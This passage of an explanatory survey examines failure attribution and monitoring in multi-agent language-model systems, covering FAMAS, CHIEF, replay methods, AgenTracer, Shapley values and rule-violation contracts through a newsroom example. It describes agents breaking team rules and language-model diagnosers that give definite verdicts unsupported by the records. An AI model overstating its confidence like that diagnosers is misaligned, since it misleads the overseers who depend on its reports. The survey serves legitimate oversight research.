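| Checker compares the figure only with the notes | 6 | 3 | 0.82 |
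| Researcher fetches the table | 6 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Writer drafts the opening paragraph early | 3 | 2 | 0.55 |

For the first action, S = 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. The misreading ranks first even though one article failed for another reason. Fetching the table is harmless but still scores 0.77 because every failed run includes it, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

FAMAS uses its own formula, which adds measures of how widely an action occurs in the runs where its agent is active and how much of that agent's activity the action accounts for. Without these measures, busy agents could dominate the ranking. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, an agent that reads files appears in the original failure but in none of the four repeats, so a simple count would tend to rank it low.

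The same example shows how spectrum analysis can avoid an error that a language model might make. Magentic-One had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper, but it searched with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results. A model reading the log attributed the failure to a later step that contained the words "Error" and "file not found". Spectrum analysis of repeated runs identified the search instead, because the inaccurate search tended to appear in failed runs, while successful runs used a better one.

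On Who&When, FAMAS found the responsible action in 29.35% of the 184 runs. Ge and colleagues describe this as 49% better than the best earlier method, which implies that method scored about 19.7%. One action in FAMAS can cover several equivalent steps, so its score may not be fully comparable with the step scores above. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other attribution methods but couldn't match the published results, and left all four methods out of their tests.

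Repeated runs show which actions tend to accompany failure, but an action can accompany failure without causing it. Suppose the researcher misread the unit in exactly the runs where it opened a mobile version of the page that left out the unit. Both actions would score 0.91, and the developers couldn't tell from the counts that the page caused the misreading. The method also needs some successes for comparison. If all ten attempts fail, every action that occurs in all of them scores 1. Repeating a task also isn't always safe, since an agent that sends money would send it again unless the developers gave it a test account.

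### Building a causal graph from a log

In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find the source of a failure using a single log, without rerunning the task. Their system, CHIEF, turns the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, then works backwards from the failure.

CHIEF first uses a language model to divide the run into subtasks, with solved examples of similar tasks as a guide. For the newsroom, the subtasks might be finding the figure, checking it and writing the article. The model compares the subtasks with the log and revises any that don't match. It then summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced in each subtask.

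Next, CHIEF adds three kinds of edge. The first links each subtask to the next, and the second links agents that work together. Both carry a description of how an error at one end could cause an error at the other, such as "if the researcher reports the wrong figure, the checker will approve the wrong figure". The third links steps that pass data to one another and records exactly what one step produced and the next received. In the newsroom, edges of this third kind would show the 42 million passing from the researcher's message to the checker and then to the article.

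To decide where the run went wrong, CHIEF has a language model write a standard for each subtask, with a goal, the conditions that should hold beforehand, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. For the first subtask, the standard might require the reported figure to match the table, including the unit. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask, looking for subtasks that fail their standard, then for agents within them, then for steps.

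This search may find several suspects, so CHIEF applies four further tests:

1. If a step received valid inputs and still produced an error, the error began there. Otherwise CHIEF looks further back.
2. If the agents went round in a loop, CHIEF blames the planner if it kept giving the same instructions, or the agent carrying them out if the planner tried new approaches and the results stayed bad.
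3. If a wrong value passed between steps, CHIEF follows it back to the step that first turned correct data into incorrect data.
4. If a later step repaired a mistake, CHIEF stops treating it as a cause.

In the bus article example, the researcher received a correct table but produced a wrong figure, which the writer and the checker then received. CHIEF would therefore probably blame the researcher. The first test suits an agent that uses the data it receives, but it suits a checker less well, because a checker's job is to notice when that data is wrong.

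On the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, CHIEF identified the right agent in 76.8% of cases and the right step in 52.0%. On the Magentic-One runs, it identified the right agent in 77.6% and the right step in 29.3%. These scores are higher than the Who&When scores in the table above, but CHIEF takes its solved examples from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the Who&When tasks. A newsroom with no solved examples of its own work might get less accurate results.

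### What makes an edge causal?

An edge from the researcher to the checker is causal if changing what the researcher did, with everything before it held fixed, would change the checker's action or the probability of that action. CHIEF does not require its edges to pass this test. An edge between subtasks shows that one followed the other, and the attached description of how an error might spread is a language model's hypothesis.

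The data edges have better support, because the log can show that the checker received the researcher's figure of 42 million. As with a vector clock, though, the edge doesn't show whether the checker used the figure. If the checker approves everything, the figure determined which number appeared in the article but didn't affect the approval.

DCFA sets stricter conditions for an edge. The first step must come before the second, be necessary for it (the second would not have happened without the first), and be sufficient to bring it about. DCFA checks necessity and sufficiency by describing the situation to a language model and asking for a yes or no. It doesn't intervene, although Wang, Wang and colleagues write these two conditions with "do", the standard notation for an intervention in causal inference.

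A yes-or-no answer can also depend on unstated assumptions. For example, the researcher's misreading was sufficient to cause the wrong article if the checker behaves as it did in this run, but not if the checker might open the table. The model's answer therefore depends on an assumption about how the checker usually behaves, and a single log is poor evidence of that.

DCFA then estimates the value of each correction in a similar way, using a corrected version of the run written by a language model. For each step, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to and including that one with the original steps after it, and a model predicts the outcome. The step's score is how much its correction increases the predicted answer's similarity to the correct answer. For example, if the similarity is 0.3 with the first step corrected and 0.8 with the first two corrected, the second step scores 0.5. The agents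 never act on the corrected steps, so the score depends on predicted outcomes. This part of DCFA raised its overall accuracy from 30.0% to 32.7% but increased the running time from 32 to 300 seconds.

Qi and colleagues group methods like CHIEF with work that mainly tries to recover causal relationships from logs, rather than estimate effects within a known structure. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, a language-model agent searches the log, adds and removes parts of a graph as it reads, and then names the agent and step it judges responsible and gives a reason. Such graphs can narrow a long log to a few plausible routes for an error. Testing whether a route was causal requires changing a step and running the agents again, as AgenTracer does.

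### Can a failure have several culprits?

Many failures have more than one reasonable explanation. Xia and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, according to Wikipedia. A recycling expert agent repeatedly failed to find the price per bottle, and a validation expert agent then used an assumed price. The validation expert later said that Wikipedia should be checked again, but another agent ended the run. Xia and colleagues consider the assumed price the decisive error. A developer could also reasonably blame the failed search, since a correct price would have made the assumption unnecessary, or the decision to stop before the recheck.

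The annotators' disagreements suggest that such cases are fairly common. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before discussion and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so even experienced annotators had 36% as much disagreement about the step as chance would produce. They agreed on every label after discussion, but some may still have thought that another answer was defensible.

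This ambiguity can lower accuracy scores. If the label for the bus article names the researcher, a diagnoser that names the checker gets no credit, although correcting the checker could also have saved the article. But ambiguity alone can't easily explain scores as low as 30%. If every failed run had two equally good answers and the label recorded one at random, a diagnoser that always named one of the two would still match the label half the time. For it to score only 30%, there would have to be more than three equally good answers per run.

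A single label is practical because it gives a developer a place to start, such as the researcher's step if correcting it would have saved the article, even if correcting the checker would have worked too. One label per run also makes it easy to count which agents fail most often.

However, the earliest repairable step isn't always the best one to repair. Suppose that among 1,000 figures, the researcher misreads 50, other agents introduce 30 more errors, and the checker approves all 80. The earliest-step rule attributes 50 of these failures to the researcher and none to the checker. Repairing the researcher would prevent at most 50 wrong figures, while repairing the checker so that it caught 90% of wrong figures would prevent 72. A benchmark could list every step whose correction would have prevented the failure and give credit for naming any of them. The formal definition already identifies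 this set before selecting the earliest step.

The practical argument also depends on whether the labelled step can be repaired. Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from problems in a system's design, and that correcting one step might not lead to success over a long run. The annotators still had to choose a step in those cases, so a developer who follows such a label may fix a real mistake and see the task fail again.

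## What do replay and counterfactual scoring add to a trace?

A trace records only what happened in a run, so a developer who wants to test a correction has to apply it and let the agents continue.

### Watching a step and changing it

Suppose the newsroom's log covers 100 articles, and the editor wants to know whether it helps when the checker opens the original table. The checker opened the table for 50 articles, and 9 of them were wrong. It didn't open it for the other 50, and 21 of those were wrong. The editor might expect that forcing the checker to open every table would remove many of the errors. But the counts look different when the editor separates easy tables from hard ones:

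| Tables | Table opened | Table not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 wrong out of 40 | 1 wrong out of 10 |
| Hard | 5 wrong out of 10 | 20 wrong out of 40 |

Whether or not the checker opens the table, 10% of articles based on easy tables and 50% of those based on hard tables are wrong, because the researcher misreads hard tables more often. The checker also opens easy tables more often, so opening a table is correlated with a correct article but doesn't cause it. If a rule made the checker open all 100 tables, about 30 articles would still be wrong.

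Causal inference has separate notation for the two quantities. P(wrong | opened) is the error rate among runs in which the checker happened to open the table, here 18%. P(wrong | do(opened)) is the rate when somebody makes the checker open it, here 30%. The editor could correct the first figure here by splitting the counts by difficulty, but only because the log shows which tables were hard. With an intervention, the editor doesn't need to know what else differed between the runs, because a table's difficulty no longer affects whether the checker opens it.

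### Shared-prefix replay

The editor could test the change by rerunning the whole bus article job with a checker that opens the table. Suppose the researcher misreads this table in 20% of runs, the old checker catches nothing, and the new one catches 90% of wrong figures. Full reruns would produce a correct article 80% of the time with the old checker and 98% with the new one. A single successful rerun would be weak evidence that the new checker helps, since the researcher probably read the table correctly in that run. The editor would need several dozen runs of each version to tell the two rates apart.

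Han gives the same reason for not testing a broken rule with a plain rerun: the models that act before the rule would write different reports, which could change the outcome. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that full reruns are costly.

Shared-prefix replay keeps the researcher's mistake in place and changes only what comes after it. The prefix is the part of the run before the step under study. The procedure has six steps:

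1. Record the original run, including every model reply, every tool result and the state of files and shared notes.
2. Choose a step, such as the checker's approval.
3. Rebuild the system as it stood just before that step, and compare the result with the record.
4. Make several copies. In some, the checker acts as it did originally. In the others, it opens the table.
5. Let the agents continue on their own in every copy.
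6. Compare how often each version succeeds.

At the rates above, all the unchanged copies would fail and 90% of the changed ones would succeed, so a few continuations would be enough.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one way to carry out the third step. The program restarts the system and intercepts its calls to models and tools. Until the changed step, it returns the recorded result for each call that matches the recording, and stops if a call doesn't match. From the changed step onward, everything runs live. Rebuilding can be quite accurate. *The Replay Gap* (2026) repeated the recorded actions in fresh containers, and only one of 11,702 actions produced a different return code. A return code only signals success or failure, though, so actions with matching codes may still have produced different text.

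The unchanged copies are necessary because agents rarely do the same thing twice. *The Replay Gap* measured how far the actions after the split differed from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means identical. Unchanged copies averaged between 0.09 and 0.72, depending on the experiment, while branches that switched to another model averaged between 0.58 and 0.95. Without the unchanged copies for comparison, someone could easily attribute all of the difference in the switched branches to the new model.

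Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into a score, which they call causal repair:

causal repair = (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / k

Here k is the number of continuations of each kind, set to five. If four continuations succeed with the correction and one succeeds without it, the score is 60 percentage points. The continuations without the correction serve as a control, which Dream2Discern lacked.

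The tests use a simulated back office for an online retailer, where one agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points over 62 failures, and every model failed to repair the same five. The scoring needs no labelled step, so in the newsroom a diagnosing model could earn credit for correcting either the researcher or the checker. However, a successful repair doesn't show that the failure began at the repaired step.

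### Letting the agent decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step's influence by giving the same model the same input and having it decide again several times. This basic test doesn't require a correction to the step. If the outcome hardly ever changes, the step had little influence on it. Shah's system can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch the model.

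Deciding a step again also reruns everything after it. If the editor repeats the writer's harmless request, the researcher reads the table again and may get the unit right this time, which makes the request seem to have caused the failure. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a clear effect on the outcome. In the bus article's run, this is the checker's approval if the checker sometimes opens the table, and the researcher's reading if the checker never does. The decisive error step is instead the earliest step where a correction would have saved the run, so the two rules can lead the editor to blame different agents. Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known causes, which shows that the calculation works but not how well it handles real failures.

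### AgenTracer

Replay takes a lot of compute, so in *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it to produce training examples for a model that can then diagnose failures without replay. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

When a run fails, a language model called the analyser receives its record, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, the analyser proposes a small correction that shouldn't give away the solution, and the system simulates the rest of the run. If the simulated run still fails, the analyser moves to the next step. The label comes from the first correction that leads to success.

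Successful runs supply labels in the opposite way. The program picks random steps, and a language model corrupts the action at each one. If the run then fails, the corrupted step becomes the label. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

Zhang and colleagues used these to train AgenTracer-8B, which starts from the open model Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning, half of the reward depends on naming the right agent and half on naming a step close to the labelled one. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When when the models didn't see the correct answer to the task:

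| Model | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 39.5 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |

Training greatly improved a small model, especially at finding the step. But the table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that AgenTracer-8B consistently beats much larger models. Both larger models beat it in one column of the CaptainAgent results. On Magentic-One, it found the step in just one more run than Claude Sonnet 4, out of 58. Some of its training tasks also came from GAIA, which supplied tasks for Who&When.

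Zhang and colleagues gave three multi-agent systems the written reasoning behind AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses before their next attempt, and performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%. Two older feedback methods, both running on GPT-4.1, did worse over the same three rounds, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain.

The counterfactual labels are uncertain because the published procedure runs only one continuation for each correction and has no control run in which the step is left unchanged. Suppose the decisive error is at step 8, and a failed run has a 10% chance of succeeding whenever the agents continue from an earlier step. The procedure tries the seven earlier steps first, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds by luck, and that the label names a harmless step, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

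*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a further objection from the later benchmark Who&When Pro, which is that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before the correction can also change. Nobody has reported how often this happens.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Correcting one step at a time can't show how errors combine. Shapley values try to account for this by averaging over combinations. If N is a set of n errors, the value for error i is

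φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other errors, including the empty group. v(S) is 1 if the article is still wrong after every error outside S is fixed, and 0 if it is correct. The second bracket is the change in v from adding error i to S, and the first is the weight given to that change. With two errors, both weights are ½.

In the original newsroom run, the article is wrong only if the researcher misreads the table and the checker fails to notice. In the second case, the checker adds the bus fare itself instead of reviewing the passenger numbers. The researcher gets the passenger number wrong and the checker gets the fare wrong, and either mistake alone would make the article wrong.

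| Errors that remain | v if both are needed | v if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher's only | 0 | 1 |
| Checker's only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The researcher's value when both errors are needed is

½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

and when either is enough it is

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The checker's value is also 0.5 in both cases, but the editor should act differently in each. Repairing either agent prevents the failure if it requires both errors, but the editor has to repair both agents if either error is enough to cause it. The editor can see this difference in the four values of v, but not in the equal scores calculated from them.

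One extra number would recover the difference:

v(both) − v(researcher's only) − v(checker's only) + v(none)

It equals 1 when the failure needs both errors and −1 when either error alone is enough. A monitor that reports Shapley values for a pair of agents has already measured all four outcomes, so it could print this number beside those values without further measurements.

### Extreme events in simulated societies

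The number of combinations grows quickly with more agents. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies Shapley values to every action in simulations of three societies of language-model agents. In the first, ten agents decide how much to work and consume. In the second, ten agents trade in a financial market, and in the third, twenty agents like or dislike posts on a social network. An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk passes a threshold that experts have set. The measure is the unpredictability of inflation for the economy, the unpredictability of returns for the market, and how far the agents' beliefs differ for the network.

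An average run of the economy contains about 338 actions. To score them, the program replays the run many times, keeping some of the recorded actions and replacing the others with safe actions written by experts. It can't try all 2³³⁸ combinations, so it samples 1,000 at random. In smaller runs with only 20 actions, where the exact scores can be computed, 1,000 samples gave very close estimates (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match).

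Every action in these replays is either recorded or safe, so no agent can respond to the change. If one trader's panic made another trader sell, the replay would remove the panic but keep the sale. The scores therefore include an action's effect through the simulated market but not its effect on other agents' decisions.

To check the Shapley scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. With GPT-4o mini agents, replacing ten actions cut the risk by 45% in the economy, 60% in the market and 40% in the social network. Replacing ten actions chosen by AgenTracer's method cut it by 27%, 22% and 39%. The Shapley method did best in 24 of the 30 comparisons. The test isn't entirely fair, because it makes the same replacements that the Shapley method uses to calculate its scores. In the economy with Qwen-Plus agents,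 replacing the top three actions increased the risk by 32%.

The paper draws five general conclusions, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Risk either builds up early or appears suddenly | Clear. In the economy, most of the risk had formed when 46% to 79% of the run was still left. In the social network it formed almost at the end. |
| A few agents drive the event | Moderate in the economy, weak in the social network |
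| Agents that contribute most behave least steadily | Holds for most models, but the correlation was slightly negative for GPT-4o in the social network |
| Agents raise or lower risk together | Holds in the economy and the social network, doubtful in the market |
| A few kinds of behaviour account for most of the risk | Fairly consistent in all three |

Tang and colleagues base the second conclusion on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. In the social network, it lies between 0.33 and 0.40. If twenty agents contributed in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, the coefficient would be 0.32 and the top four would account for only 35% of the total, so removing a "small subset" of such agents would leave most of the risk in place.

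The measure behind the fourth conclusion is 1 when all agents push the risk in the same direction and 0 when their effects cancel out. In the market, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.35. Ten agents with effects of equal size and random direction would average about 0.25, so the traders may have barely moved together.

### MACIE

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) applies similar ideas to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards how to act in a game or simulation. MACIE fits a causal model to recorded episodes and uses it to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted at random. An agent's contribution is the actual outcome minus this estimate. An optional stage replaces these contributions with Shapley values. The tests cover 90 episodes in four environments with two or three agents each.

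In one of them, two predators chase prey. The first predator's contribution was −8.3, meaning the team would have done better if that predator had moved at random. A developer would find this useful, but the scores depend on the learned model, which explained only 62% to 78% of the variation in the data it was fitted to.

MACIE also measures how pairs of agents interact. Its synergy score is the full team's outcome, minus the outcome with both agents acting at random, minus each agent's individual contribution. Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy, but these labels are reversed in two simple cases. If two agents succeed only together, the team's outcome is 1, randomising both gives 0, and each agent's contribution is 1 because randomising either one ruins the result. The score is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, which counts as interference.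 If either agent could succeed alone, both contributions are 0 and the score is 1, which counts as cooperation even though each agent makes the other redundant.

Another measure, the synergy index, compares the team's outcome with the sum of the outcomes from runs in which only one agent is active and the others act at random. The index was highest, at 0.461, for a navigation game that the agents played badly. Their average result was −73, and the Shapley values imply that three random agents would have scored about −47. The index adds up the penalties from three separate runs and compares the total with the penalty from a single run of the whole team, which makes the team look good.

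### What limits replay

The most obvious limit is the amount of computing replay requires. To test every step of a 50-step run with five changed and five unchanged continuations, a developer would need 500 continuations, which take about as much computing as 250 full runs. Five continuations also give only a rough estimate. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a method that predicts which steps matter without any replay, but reports that replay is more accurate when a developer can run enough of it.

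A model's answers to the same input can vary even when a developer asks for its most likely answer every time. Shah explains that a hosted model's arithmetic can vary slightly with the number of requests it processes together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed can repeat its answers exactly. For hosted models, the developer has to run the continuations repeatedly and compare outcome rates.

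The rebuilt system may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. When they restored a state five times with the same seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, the five copies always agreed. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low failure rate, and in 20 at a higher rate. The saved states didn't record how far the original run had got through the sequence, and adding that removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would have missed the problem, and so would comparing final results, which were the same throughout. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

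Replay, like spectrum analysis, can repeat a payment or an email unless the developers give the agent test accounts. Using stored tool results also avoids this. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro uses them in its replays. But stored results cover only the calls made in the original run. If the newsroom's checker opens a table that no agent opened in that run, there is no stored result to return, and the live web page may have changed since then.

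A correction can also create a situation that would never have arisen. In the bus article's run, the researcher wrote 42 million in the shared notes and then sent it to the checker. If the editor corrects only the message, the checker receives 4.2 million, finds 42 million in the notes and probably rejects the right figure. To test the effect of the misreading, the editor has to start the replay before the researcher writes the notes, or correct both the notes and the message.

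Finally, a correction may be an action that no agent would have taken. For example, AgenTracer's analyser has access to the correct answer, and experts wrote the safe actions in the study of simulated societies. If the researcher misreads a table 19 times out of 20, a perfect correction would save the article, but letting the researcher try again would rarely help. The editor would learn from the correction that the misreading mattered, and from the failed retries that the newsroom needs a different researcher or a clearer table.

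### Which methods could run live?

Most of these methods start from a finished run:

| Method | What it needs | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer's labelling | A finished run and the correct answer | Afterwards, to train a diagnoser |
| AgenTracer-8B | A finished run | After a failure, before the next attempt |
| Shapley values for actions | A completed event and a safe alternative to each action | Afterwards |
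| MACIE | Recorded episodes and a learned model | Between episodes |
| Shared-prefix replay | A restorable system and a test of success | Usually afterwards, sometimes during a pause |

MACIE took an average of 0.79 seconds per environment on a laptop processor, and Weinberg describes it as suitable for real-time use. The environments were small games with two or three agents, and the runtimes given for the other methods are estimates from published results.

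Shared-prefix replay could in principle run before an irreversible action. The newsroom could pause before publication, copy its current state and let the copies continue in isolation. The editor would then see what the agents are likely to do next, but not whether the passenger number is right, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with before publication. The approach suits outcomes that a program can test by itself, such as whether software passes its tests or a payment exceeds a limit.

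A live monitor can also rely on a model's judgement, with replay used only to measure how good that judgement was. Canale and Soulis tested five models in this way on 87 runs, some of which would have succeeded without intervention. Each model saw every irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could replace one action per run, which took five points off its score. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished failures but the weakest of the five as a live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. One of the two best supervisors was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model. A newsroom therefore shouldn't choose its live monitor by how well it explains past mistakes.

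## Which inter-agent causes can the records establish, and which do they leave open?

Replay requires somebody to restore the system and run it again, but the editor often has only the records. Han asks what records can prove about whether a team of agents broke one of its own rules for sharing information.

### A broken rule behind a right answer

In one of Han's test runs, a team must choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Source agents pass reports to an aggregator, which weighs them and decides. Two independent reports support BETA, each with a weight of 2. Two reports support DELTA, each with a weight of 3, but both are copies of one wire story. The team's rule is to count such copies once, so BETA leads 4 to 3. An admission step, which decides what evidence the aggregator may use, is supposed to apply this rule.

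In this run, the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The team still correctly answered BETA. The aggregator's own instructions happened to repeat the rule, and its recorded reasoning shows that it treated the two copies as one.

The attribution methods described earlier start from a failure, so they would not cover this run. The public transcript wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a run with a working admission step could have produced the same transcript. Only the admission log shows the broken rule. The step still needs repair, since an aggregator without those extra instructions might well choose DELTA.

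### Supported, ruled out and unknown

Han's diagnostic contract defines what counts as a rule violation and lists the records that can establish one. It then gives one of three verdicts, which Han adapts from runtime verification. Let E be the available records and W(E) the set of all complete runs that could have produced them.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | Every run in W(E) breaks the rule |
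| Ruled out | No run in W(E) breaks the rule |
| Unknown | Some runs in W(E) break the rule and others don't |

The newsroom rule requires the checker to open the original table before approving a figure. With only an approval message, the editor can't tell whether the checker followed the rule. If the editor also has a complete list of the checker's tool calls and none of them opened the table, the records support a violation. If the list may have gaps, whether the checker followed the rule is still unknown.

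Removing records can make a verdict unknown but cannot reverse it. Let E′ be E with some records removed. Every run that fits E also fits E′, so W(E) is contained in W(E′). If every run in W(E′) breaks the rule, then so does every run in W(E), which means that E supports any violation that E′ supports. The same argument works for "ruled out". W(E) contains at least the run that actually happened, so it can't be empty, and E therefore can't support both verdicts.

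The proof requires anyone who removes a record to withdraw any claim of completeness that depended on it. Suppose the checker opened the table, and someone deletes the record of it but still calls the list complete. The verdict would then change from ruled out to supported, and the editor would wrongly accuse the checker of skipping that step. For this reason, under Han's contracts a missing record is never evidence that something didn't happen.

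The proof also assumes that the records are true. Before giving a verdict, a contract checks for records that contradict one another or come from the wrong source, and reports an invalid measurement if it finds any. That check would not catch a log that is false but consistent.

In the newsroom, the complete list of the checker's tool calls is enough to settle whether it opened the table, so removing the writer's drafts should not change the verdict. Han uses "witness" to mean a set of records that is sufficient by itself. A sound diagnoser should therefore answer "unknown" when the witness is missing and keep its verdict when only other records are missing.

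### How often a broken rule changed the answer

Han wrote contracts for four of the mechanisms agents use to share information. Han tested them by using shared-prefix replay to continue each run in three ways: unchanged, with one mechanism broken, and with that mechanism restored. In the main test, Han ran 72 tasks on each of four agent frameworks, which gave 288 runs with a broken mechanism.

| Mechanism | What counts as a violation | Record that can settle it | Correct answers despite the violation |
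|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Required information never reaches the agent that needs it | The input that the agent actually received | 0 of 72 |
| Admission | The team accepts or weighs evidence against its rules | The admission decision and the origin of each report | 43 of 72 |
| Shared state | An accepted item is lost, out of date or overwritten | The state before and after the update | 0 of 72 |
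| Action | The system doesn't carry out a correct decision | The submitted action and its receipt | 0 of 72 |

The three zeros result from the design, because the break in those tests left the team no way to reach the right answer. The admission figure is more informative because in 60% of those runs, nobody could have detected the violation from the outcome.

The count of 43 successful admission runs is probably too low, because 24 of the 29 failed runs hit a limit of 1,000 tokens and stopped without an answer. When Han replayed the runs with a limit of 65,536, 58 of the 72 gave the right answer, and every run with the rule restored succeeded. So breaking the admission rule changed the outcome in about 19% of runs. In a separate test, where agents assign tasks under capacity limits, 28 of 137 runs with a broken mechanism still found the best possible assignment.

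These numbers show that a system can break its rules and still succeed, but not how often this happens in practice, since Han wrote the rules and chose how to break them. They also show that a supported violation does not by itself explain the system's answer. The contract supported all 72 admission violations, but most of them made no difference to the answer, and Han needed the replays to find out which ones did.

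The bus article is a harder case for the contracts. If the newsroom had a rule against approving a figure without opening the table, they could establish that the checker broke it. They would not cover the researcher's misreading, because Han excludes an agent's own reasoning errors unless they also break one of the four kinds of rule.

### What a language model concludes from the same records

The verdicts in the table came from ordinary code written for each contract. Han also tested whether a language model could find the violations. Its generic prompt defined the four mechanisms but didn't explain when evidence is sufficient. The model identified 76 of the 288 broken mechanisms (26.4%) from the agents' public outputs. Adding the frameworks' internal records, such as each agent's actual input and the versions of shared state, raised this to 182 (63.2%).

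The public outputs revealed little except failed actions, where the rejection is visible. With the internal records, the model found every routing failure but still missed most of the admission and shared-state violations. Han also wrote 64 cases that looked like violations but weren't, such as a log of a dropped message that nobody needed. The model wrongly reported only two of them from public outputs and one from internal records, so it was not simply reacting to suspicious wording.

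The model did worse when it had to recognise that the evidence was insufficient. When Han gave it all the records that the contracts use, and no others, it found every violation and raised no false alarms. Han then removed decisive records in 768 cases, so that "unknown" was the only justified verdict. With the generic prompt, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of these cases (75%). It also reversed its verdict, which the proof forbids, in 138 of 1,152 comparisons, and changed it in 125 of 384 cases where the missing records were irrelevant. So an editor who asked a model why an article had gone wrong could get a definite answer even if the log didn't contain enough evidence for one.

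Two longer prompts explained the contracts, one of them with five worked examples. Both did much better on the outputs they completed:

| Prompt | Usable outputs | Definite verdict when "unknown" was right | Reversed verdicts | Verdict kept after irrelevant records were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1,536 of 1,536 | 576 of 768 | 138 of 1,152 | 259 of 384 |
| Contracts | 1,199 of 1,536 | 53 of 533 | 0 of 748 | 287 of 287 |
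| Contracts with examples | 1,031 of 1,536 | 8 of 435 | 0 of 561 | 227 of 228 |

The missing outputs weaken this comparison. The two longer prompts had much tighter limits on output length than the generic one. They failed most often when the right verdict was "supported", and those are the cases the editor most needs to know about. Neither prompt met the minimum standard for usable outputs that Han had set in advance, so the study's formal result is inconclusive.

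Explaining the contracts almost certainly reduced one kind of error, giving a definite verdict where "unknown" was right. Even if every missing output had been this error, the contracts prompt would have made it in 288 of 768 cases (38%) and the prompt with examples in 341 (44%), both well below 75%.

All the language-model diagnosers in the study belong to one model lineage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so other models might behave differently.

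### Beyond Han's own benchmark

Han also looked for mechanisms in other people's software that already enforced a suitable rule and kept the right records. Four qualified: message delivery and memory in the MetaGPT framework, tool calls in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and citation handling in Co-STORM, a system whose agents research a topic through conversation. The contracts supported all 37 violations that Han introduced there and raised no false alarms on the 74 unchanged and restored runs. Other candidates failed, including an approval gate that controlled which actions an agent could take but not which evidence the team accepted.

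A diagnoser that works on one system may not work on another, though. When irrelevant records were removed, the contracts prompt kept its verdict in all 287 benchmark cases but in only 13 of 28 cases from Co-STORM. Its verdict was still "unknown" in all 28 when the decisive record was removed. A model that answers "unknown" too readily would produce this pattern. The 28 cases come from only ten tasks, and both language-model reviews that Han commissioned found the match between Co-STORM's citation rule and the admission contract ambiguous. The result supports retesting a diagnoser on each new system, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy the diagnoser will lose.

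Most existing traces can't settle these questions. Han applied the contracts to 156 multi-agent traces from TraceElephant, the benchmark that supplies each agent's complete inputs. None supported a finding that any of the four mechanisms had been violated. Nine traces ruled out a narrow kind of routing failure, and the other 147 remained unresolved. The editor could easily have a detailed trace and still be unable to prove that the checker broke a rule.

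### Six kinds of evidence about an agent

An investigator who can't settle a question from the logs may turn to the agents' own explanations or to the computations inside their models. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, describe six "channels" through which people can study an agent. They add the last two in this table to four from an earlier framework, and the newsroom examples are invented:

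| Channel | What the investigator studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Give the checker 100 wrong figures and count its approvals |
| Attributional | Which part of the input or the model an output depends on | Change the table's unit and see whether the researcher's figure changes |
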